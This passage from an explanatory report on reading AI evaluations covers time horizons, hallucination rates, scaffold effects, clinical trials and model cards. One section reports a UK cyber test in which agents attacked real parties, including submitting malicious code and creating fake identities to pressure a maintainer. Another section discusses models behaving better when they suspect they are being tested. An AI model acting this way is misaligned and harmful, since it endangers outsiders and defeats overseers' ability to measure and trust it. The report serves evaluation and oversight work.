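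### The 27-hour figure

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. They measured this on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, with checkable answers. METR's previous set had too few long tasks to measure horizons that long. When METR (2026) introduced that set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took humans eight hours or more, and METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

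*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Errors in these times carry over to the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the November figure, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more dependable than any single horizon.

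A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about 14 times as long for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus ratio comes from METR's February 2026 estimates of 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, but METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the following month. At these ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly two to five hours, though this is a rough guess because the tasks have changed since.

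### Why it does not mean 27 hours of unattended work

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* instead describes METR as measuring "how long an AI system can work independently" before a human has to step in, a reading that METR's own page explicitly rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a successful run at a 27-hour task might take only a few hours.

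Other readers leave out the failure rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve-fitting correctly but also refers to "the longest task that the model can complete". Faisal's headline has the same problem and also overstates the length, since 27 hours is about three and a half working days. The model is expected to fail half the time on tasks of that length.

Running the agent again helps less than one might expect. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt would raise the share of tasks completed from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if every attempt were a coin toss. Somebody would also have to recognise which attempt had worked. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check,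 but many office tasks don't.

METR lists further limits. Its human testers were new to each project, so a deployer's experienced staff might finish a 27-hour task much faster. The tasks are self-contained and precisely described, and agents did worse on messier ones. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so a software result can't be applied to contract law, for example.

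For the November update, METR added some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In June, METR (2026) had seen Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and judged it unlikely to be able to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

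Data from inside OpenAI show how large the gap can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured the company's agents on its own employees' work. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). On METR's tests, a model with a 27-hour horizon and a curve like that of GPT-5 or Opus 4.6 would complete about 76% to 86% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents may have had shorter horizons than the best public model, but the difference is still large. Success also varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

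Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far wider at 80% success. Naam estimates that the horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those extrapolations come from a separate index of model ability rather than from METR's tests, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Critics have also suggested that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the real-work horizons look too short.

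The horizon figure can also lead readers to underestimate an agent. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, describes agents doing better than "a naive reading" of their horizon would have suggested. A deployer who treats the horizon as an upper limit could rule out a longer task that an agent would handle well, particularly one with precise instructions and a good automatic test.

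### What a deployer can do with a time horizon

A time horizon is useful for deciding whether longer software tasks are worth a trial, which models to include, and how soon to repeat a failed trial. If horizons double every few months, a result from last winter is probably out of date. A manager cannot use the horizon to decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised or to estimate how many employees the agent could replace.

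Some people use it for such purposes anyway. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *AI Doubling Rate*, a page of course material, recommends using METR's figures to plan pilots and staffing. These examples are public commentary and general advice, and they do not show that misreading the number led any organisation to deploy an agent.

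A deployer should instead collect tasks its staff have already finished, sort them by type, and run the agent on them with the tools and permissions it would have once deployed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of this kind at the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led Epoch's index of general ability.

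The test should record how often the agent succeeds at each type of task, how long staff spend checking the results, and how many failures they miss. It also has to be large enough to show the reliability the deployer needs. By the 3/*n* rule used above for medical scribes, 60 tasks of one type without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. If the agent succeeds at half of 20 mixed tasks, that may justify more testing but not removing the reviewer.

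### What the hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calculates its hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on many topics. A model can answer a question or decline to. The rate is

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. In October, Artificial Analysis had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The different settings make close comparisons unreliable, but they seem unlikely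 to explain the gap between 59% and 4%.

The company's wording is easy to misread. It writes that the two OpenAI models "hallucinate at a rate of 59% and 55%" and explains in the next sentence that this measures guessing, so anyone who quotes only the first sentence leaves out the definition.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. The rate applies only to the 40% it doesn't answer correctly, so the model gives wrong answers to 0.59 × 40% = 23.6% of all questions and declines the remaining 16% or so. Of the answers it gives, 23.6 / (60 + 23.6) = 28% are wrong. This figure, equivalent to 1 − PPV for a medical alarm, matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

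The word "hallucination" also covers different measurements. The 1.47% rate for AI-written clinical notes, described earlier, came from checking sentences in summaries. That rate and GPT-6.2 Astra's count different errors and divide them by different totals, so comparing them does not show that the note-taking system is 40 times as truthful.

### How a model can know more and have a worse rate

GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the test's questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate measures only a model's caution about guessing, which is separate from its knowledge.

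The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Imagine a model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 300. Its rate is 300 / 600, or 50%. Its successor correctly answers 200 of the questions the first model declined and otherwise performs the same. It gets 600 right, gets 300 wrong and declines 100, so its rate is 300 / 400, or 75%, even though it is more useful and makes no more mistakes. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

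The next table compares three invented models on 1,000 questions. Model A is the one from the worked example.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 350 | 400 |
| Wrong | 236 | 260 | 24 |
| Declined | 164 | 390 | 576 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 40% | 4% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 43% | 6% |

A buyer who chose between models A and B by hallucination rate would pick B, which gives fewer correct answers and more wrong ones, so its answers are less reliable. Model C gives very few wrong answers but leaves more than half of the questions unanswered.

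### Choosing a model for factual questions

The hallucination rate can help a deployer decide whether a model needs a check on uncertain answers, and which models to try where "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. A library help desk that can pass hard questions to a librarian has good reason to consider models with low rates. But the library can't predict from the rate alone how many wrong answers its visitors would receive. That also depends on how many of their questions the model can answer, and everyday questions may be much easier than those in the test. The rate also doesn't measure how faithfully a model summarises a document.

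Search tools and added instructions can change the results, so a deployer should test the finished product on a sample of its users' real questions. The sample should include some that have no answer, such as one about a service the library doesn't offer. Staff should count correct, wrong and declined answers separately, then decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a declined one.

If a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as a declined one, Model A's errors and refusals per 1,000 questions are together as bad as 236*k* + 164 declined answers, and Model C's are as bad as 24*k* + 576. The two totals are equal when *k* is about 1.9, and Model C is better above that. A quiz app, where a wrong answer is only slightly more annoying than none, would do better with Model A. A pharmacy's information line, where a wrong dose could injure someone, should use Model C and have a pharmacist available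 for the many questions it declines.

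## Language models tested alone and deployed inside other software

Testers measure a model's time horizon or hallucination rate while running it in their own software. Most customers use the model inside a product, such as a coding tool or a help-desk assistant, whose developer has given it different instructions and connected it to different tools. Changing this surrounding software, called the scaffold, can change how capable and safe the same model appears.

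### What a scaffold changes

A language model takes in text and returns text, and the software around it, called the scaffold, determines what goes in and what happens to the output. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the scaffold combines the user's message with standing instructions, any retrieved documents and the results of earlier steps. The model's output then goes either to the user or to a tool, as a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the next input, so the model can work through a long task in a loop.

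Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on a model whose developer tested it with single questions. The insurer uses the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to request short answers, which may remove caveats the model gave in testing. The product accepts only "approve", "reject" or "refer", while the test allowed free replies. It sends long claims to the model in separate parts, so no single call covers the whole claim. It can also issue payments, so the model's errors can cause incorrect payments, which they could not do in the test.

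When a product built on a language model fails, its builders often can't tell which part caused the failure. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built on other companies' models. Many had collected test results but could not use them to improve their products, because a bad answer might come from the prompt, the retrieval system or the model. A controlled experiment can separate these causes by keeping the model and the questions the same and changing only the scaffold (the software around the model).

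### Sixty thousand answers from six models

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran such an experiment on six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model received 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the resulting 62,808 answers. Most of the rest (2,000) came from an older Gemini model used by mistake, so there are no Gemini results for one benchmark.

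The first scaffold, *ReAct*, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, here a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In the *map-reduce* scaffold, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

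On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe by the benchmarks' standards. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold, and Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences this small as negligible. With map-reduce, it was 68.6%.

| Benchmark | What counts as a safe answer | Direct | Change with map-reduce (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 |
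| BBQ | Not relying on a social stereotype | 90.8% | about −8 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 74.5% | +8.4 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user's opinion | 33.8% | +0.4 |
| All questions | | 75.9% | −7.3 |

Gringras also expresses the overall drop as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from medicine. For a drug, it is the number of patients who have to take it for one more of them to suffer a given harm. Here it is 1 divided by the increase in the failure rate:

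1 / 0.073 ≈ 14

One more answer failed its benchmark for every 14 questions sent through map-reduce instead of directly to the model. The increase was one failure for every 133 questions with ReAct and one for every 119 with the multi-agent scaffold.

A failure in this study could be a wrong answer about a popular myth or a refusal to answer a harmless question, so the number 14 doesn't mean one injured user in every 14, though it is easy to misread that way. The number also depends on the mix of questions. It was 5 on TruthfulQA alone, and it would be about 21 if the four benchmarks counted equally rather than in proportion to their size. A deployer can't use any of these figures to predict how often a system will fail for its own users.

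The effect of map-reduce varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. It lowered the overall score of Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points and that of DeepSeek by 15.1, while Gemini and Llama each gained slightly. On the sycophancy questions, the average change was 0.4 points, but Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

An average can also hide opposite effects within one benchmark. Some BBQ questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so the right reply is "unknown". The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage did contain the answer. The scaffold's critic had instructions to look for bias, and a further experiment suggests that such instructions can make models too cautious. Models replied "unknown" to 9.4% of the questions with a clear answer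 when they answered directly, and to 31.6% in a chain of four calls with aggressive instructions to check for bias. The extra calls alone are an unlikely cause, because a chain of the same length with minimal instructions changed no model's BBQ accuracy by more than 4 points. A company that added this kind of reviewer to make its product fairer could end up with a product that more often replies "unknown" when the answer is available.

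Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The reason to test each product is therefore that particular combinations went badly, not that scaffolds generally make models less safe. Gringras also advises against deciding whether to deploy based on one combined safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.88.

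### Changes of format that look like changes in safety

Most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually lost the answer options when it split a question. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. Half had options at the start, but none of the first sub-questions included them, and only three of the second and five of the third did. Without options, the model answered the sub-questions as open questions. The final call included the original question and its options, but the model had to choose between them using answers to different questions.

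Restoring the options recovered much of the loss in safe answers for some models. On 200 questions, Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. The corresponding counts were 176, 146 and 158 for GPT-5.2, a smaller recovery, and 158, 143 and 143 for Llama, which did not recover at all.

Answer format can change a score even without a scaffold. Gringras asked five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table includes MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for comparison.

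| | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Part of each of these gaps may come from the marking, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers by finding the chosen letter, while another language model judged the open ones. The gaps therefore don't show that the models became less biased when they wrote in sentences. The format also affected which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus was ahead in open answers (75.0% to 60.0%).

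Map-reduce turned questions into open ones and lowered scores on two of the three safety benchmarks, but open answers scored higher on all three in this experiment, so the open format alone is unlikely to explain the drop. More plausibly, the model answered fragments of a question and then had to fit the results to options it hadn't considered, though Gringras's experiments can't confirm this. Some answers were also counted as unsafe only because the marking program couldn't find a choice in them. These made up 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers through map-reduce, and without them its drop on multiple-choice questions is 10.7 points rather than 14.7.

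Detecting refusals by keywords also caused errors in an earlier version of the paper. When Gringras used a language model as the judge instead, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be reversed, overstated or artefacts of the scoring. An apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6.

The map-reduce drop is a real problem for a deployer whatever its cause, because customers get the worse answers, but the remedy depends on the cause. A company that blamed the model might switch suppliers when it only needed to pass the whole question to every step. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, did pass the whole question along and lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28. Documentation that states only "tested with map-reduce" would therefore omit the most important detail, which is whether every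 step received the whole question.

Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to build most of the test software, which might have favoured that model. Without Opus, the average map-reduce drop is smaller but still 5.6 points. The scaffolds were also simpler than most commercial products and had no web search. The study did not cover more dangerous behaviour, such as deception or help with cyberattacks.

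### One coding model under four scaffolds

Scaffolds can affect a model's measured ability even more than its measured safety. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 100 turns. The table shows the general model Qwen3-32B and three models that developers made by training it further for coding.

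| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |

Nex-N1 solved 254 of the problems under Claude Code, 131 under OpenCode and 78 under mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code. It was the best of the three coding models under Claude Code and the worst under mini-swe-agent. A company that chose Nex-N1 for its Claude Code score and then ran it under mini-swe-agent would have solved fewer than half as many problems as it would have with SWE-Lego.

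Some of the failures had simple technical causes. SWE-Lego writes its tool commands in a format that OpenCode can't read, so most of its attempts there contained no usable action. Requests from Nex-N1 and SERA at first failed completely under Claude Code because of a mismatch in the permitted input length. The researchers fixed this before measuring the scores in the table. A deployer who hit either problem without recognising it could easily conclude that the model was bad at programming.

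Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to planning. Scaffolds differ in when the model is supposed to plan, act and recover from errors, and most open coding models were trained on records of work in a single scaffold, OpenHands. As evidence, they note that scores varied less between scaffolds, in percentage points, for the general models than for the coding models. The contrast is weaker in relative terms, since Nex-N1's worst score was 31% of its best and the original Qwen3-32B's was 28%. Nex-N1 was also trained on a wider variety of formats, but its score still dropped.

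A direct test gives limited support to the idea that planning explains the gap between Claude Code and OpenCode. Having Nex-N1 write a plan first raised its score from 50.8% to 52.8% under Claude Code and from 26.2% to 28.0% under OpenCode, which left the gap at about 25 points. Plans by stronger models helped more, but they would probably help in any scaffold. Whatever explains the gap, a coding score is of little use to a deployer without the name and version of the scaffold.

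### Doctors who used GPT-4

Users can change a system's results as much as software can. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

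The higher score came from GPT-4 working without a doctor, using a prompt the researchers had written carefully. In the other part of the trial, doctors wrote their own prompts and were free to disregard GPT-4's answers. A hospital that read only the result for GPT-4 alone might have missed these differences and expected a large benefit from giving doctors access.

In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues redesigned the workflow. The doctor and a customised GPT system each assessed the case independently, and the software then set out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 participants averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with the usual sources. The AI alone scored 90%. The redesign probably helped, but the trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much of the gain came from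 the new workflow. Both trials used written cases with the relevant facts already gathered, so neither shows how well doctors and AI work together with patients in a clinic.

### Stating the scope of a claim

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the general problem as

B = f(M, S, C)

where *B* is the behaviour of the deployed system, *M* the model, *S* the scaffold and *C* the context, including the users, the task and any human oversight. A test of *M* can't determine *B* unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference. They give the example of two medical products built on one model. The first answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the second must ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone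 could tell the two products apart.

They also ran a small experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Its four "scaffolds" were only system prompts: a plain one, one that asked the model to clarify vague requests, one that asked it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one that asked it to state its uncertainty and suggest ways to check the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under all four, for 180 transcripts in total. Two raters who didn't know which system prompt was in use scored how well each answer helped the user to verify it, from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the 12 prompts that left out important details:

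| | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The instruction worked every time for Claude and had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama seemed to do worse with it, but each average comes from only 12 answers, and Llama's differences across the four prompts could be chance. The study had no real users, so it can't show whether anyone would have checked the answers. Still, the result for Claude is large and consistent enough to show that an instruction can greatly change one model's answers without having a similar effect on another's. An integrator that replaces the model in its product can't assume that its old prompts will keep working.

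Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers attach a *scope-of-claim statement* to their results. Researchers would report a model's score on named measures, with a given scaffold and in a given context, instead of saying that the model "is aligned". The statement is the last row of a six-row template. The other rows cover the level of the claim (from the model alone up to the deployed system), the tests of the model, the tests of its interaction with users, the scaffold, and the context. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry.

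For the coding study, such a statement might read: "Nex-N1 solved 50.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt each, under Claude Code 2.0.76 with a limit of 100 turns. This result does not cover other scaffolds or private code written to a company's own conventions." Adding these two sentences to a model card could save a buyer from an expensive mistake.

Vishwarupe and colleagues hold that evidence from a lower level, such as a test of the model alone, gives an upper bound on what the deployed system will do. This part of their proposal is doubtful because their own experiment contradicts it. Claude scored far higher with the right prompt than without it, so a test of the model alone can underestimate the deployed system's performance as well as overestimate it.

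The template also can't supply missing results. Developers can't test their models in every product that customers might build, so an accurate card will have many gaps. As with medical scribes, the integrator has to fill the relevant gaps by testing the finished product.

### A UK test with internet access on and safeguards off

The settings of a test matter especially when the result is alarming. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious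 code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

Several conditions made this behaviour possible or more likely:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions.
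- It had not told the agents to leave real people and systems alone.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules.
- Nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI noticed only when its general security system detected unusual traffic.

The faulty prompt does not fully excuse the agents' behavior, because they also went outside the task's scope in runs with correct instructions. But repeating only that "Mythos 5 attacked a real software project" leaves out what a deployer needs to judge its own risk. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic likewise stresses that the model was intentionally run without cyber safeguards and with internet access. The company first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers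 find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Even the rate of misbehaviour is hard to apply to other settings. Mythos 5 apparently misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs it took part in (21%), but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Repeating the test from a clean start could give a quite different figure.

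AISI cautions that its set-up doesn't reflect how the public gets these models. That is true of Claude Fable 5, the public version, but the caution is less reassuring for the organisations that Anthropic has invited to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 comes without Fable 5's safety classifiers. If one of these organisations gave an agent a hard task and open internet access, the agent's conditions would resemble those in AISI's test in at least two important ways.

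Reports of reassuring results have to include the same settings. If AISI had cut off the agents' internet access and seen no attacks on outsiders, it would have learned little about how the agents behave online.

A full record also includes what the testers told the model. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions in those tests said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A record could correctly list internet access as on for both those tests and AISI's, but an agent that attacks a company it believes is simulated gives weaker evidence of bad intent than one that knows its target is real.

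### When a model suspects a test

At first, AISI could not say how far the agent in the UK test believed the scenario was fictional. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, reports that when AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. That makes it hard to explain the behaviour as a harmless misunderstanding.

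Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they behave better in general or mainly when they suspect that someone is watching.

An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test may break rules more often in deployment than in a developer's trials. Suppose it breaks a rule in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 80% of the developer's trials, the developer measures a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it suspects one in only 10% of its work for a customer, the rate there is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%, even with the same model, scaffold and tasks. The developer can report how often the model mentioned a test, and how often it misbehaved with and without such remarks. But a model may suspect a test without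 mentioning it, so the customer can't fully correct for the difference.

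## What public model cards leave out or overstate

Anyone can download a free model from a site such as Hugging Face, where the uploader decides what to write in the model card, if anything. Several research teams have surveyed these cards for facts a deployer would need, such as the test data, known limits and uses to avoid. They found that most cards cover how the developer trained the model, but far fewer cover how it was tested or where it fails.

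### What 32,000 cards contained

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the usual baseline. It surveys the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 had a card. The paper reports this share as 44.2%, but its own counts work out to 42.8%. Fewer than half of the models had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

A keyword search then showed which of the usual sections each card included.

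| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

An evaluation section doesn't necessarily describe the conditions a model was tested under. Only 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section, and 37.8% of those sections discussed the test data, which works out to 5.8% of all cards, or about one in 17. Some developers may have described the data elsewhere on the card. Scores also tended to cover the whole test set rather than separate groups of people. The share of cards with a limitations or evaluation section was falling as the site grew.

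Counting headings can make cards look more informative than they are. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) covers 378 cards from July 2022. About 52% had a heading for intended use, but 31% had the heading with nothing under it. Only one card had a section on caveats and recommendations.

### Adding cards to 42 popular models

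Liang's team also tested whether a better card leads more people to use a model. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the week after. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

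In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, they rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group didn't change significantly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, and the comparison group was measured over the same weeks. Both batches were small, and a few models that happened to become popular could have moved the average for 16 models.

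Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely. Suppose a model has 1,000 downloads a week, 100 of them by people who want it for something it does badly. After a new card goes up, the total rises to 1,290. The card may have attracted 390 suitable users and put off all 100 unsuitable ones, or attracted 290 more unsuitable ones. A card with an effective warning could even reduce downloads, which would have counted as a failure in this experiment.

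### Five hundred sentiment models

Companies use sentiment models, which label text as positive, negative or neutral, to sort reviews and social media posts. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most-downloaded of the 1,207 three-label sentiment models found on Hugging Face in August 2024. Four people checked every model card for the 39 items in the site's template and decided by majority vote whether each was complete, partial or absent.

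| Item | Cards with no information |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope uses | 99% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Recommendations | 96% |
| Direct use | 85% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Training data | 68% |

About 74% of the cards had no information about evaluation. For 23% of the models, a user could not tell which output meant "positive", because the model returned labels such as "LABEL_0" that the developer had not explained.

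These percentages give a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. The 100 most popular of the 500 models accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads, so hardly anyone used the other 400. More popular models also tended to have fuller cards, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement). But only about 20 of the 500 cards covered risks and limitations, so roughly 80 or more of the 100 most popular models lacked this information.

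A card's completeness was also a poor guide to the model's measured performance, with a correlation never above about 0.23.

### Did 88% of authors overstate performance?

Kadasi and colleagues also claim that about 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance. They measured performance by *F1*, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The researchers calculated F1 for each label in turn, treating that label as the alert, and averaged the three scores. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.33 if the labels are equally common.

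About 60% of the cards reported no score. The researchers could seldom repeat the tests behind the scores that were reported, because almost no card identified the test data. Instead, they ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and compared the results with the scores on the cards. About 88% of the models did worse than their cards reported.

The 88% in that comparison shows that scores on these cards usually failed to transfer to other text. It doesn't show that anybody reported a false score. A developer may correctly measure 0.80 on hotel reviews, and the same model may then get 0.60 on financial news. Kadasi and colleagues acknowledge in their detailed account that the original scores may come from other datasets, but in their abstract and summary they accuse developers of overstating. The retest may even have inflated some models' scores,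 since about 55 had trained on one of the three public datasets and the researchers included the training portions.

In a further test, the team collected fresh comments from ten Reddit forums about Asian countries, most of them political, and four students labelled 1,000 of them by hand. The models' mean F1 on these comments was 0.41, not far above guessing, compared with the mean of 0.74 reported on the cards.

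Several things besides optimistic developers could have widened this gap:

- Many of the models were built for other languages. Judging by their names, about half of the 50 most-downloaded were for languages such as German, Russian or Indonesian, and the students labelled the comments as English speakers.
- The students often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even an excellent model would have missed some of the labels.
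- The two means may cover different models, since the 0.74 can include only models with a reported score, while the researchers ran the whole set on Reddit.

The language problem also affects one of the study's main examples of a popular model that performs badly, a German sentiment model that ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on a set of English tweets. Using it for English would be a mistake, but a company should be able to tell that from the model's name alone.

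Showing that a reported score is wrong requires rerunning the model on the same test data with the same settings, and even then honest testers can disagree. Reuel and colleagues found one organisation reporting 84.7% for GPT-5 on the MATH-500 problems and another reporting 98.9%. Of the 213 GPT-5 results they catalogued, 202 lacked the setting for the randomness of the answers, the setting for their maximum length, or both, so readers often can't tell whether different settings explain such a gap.

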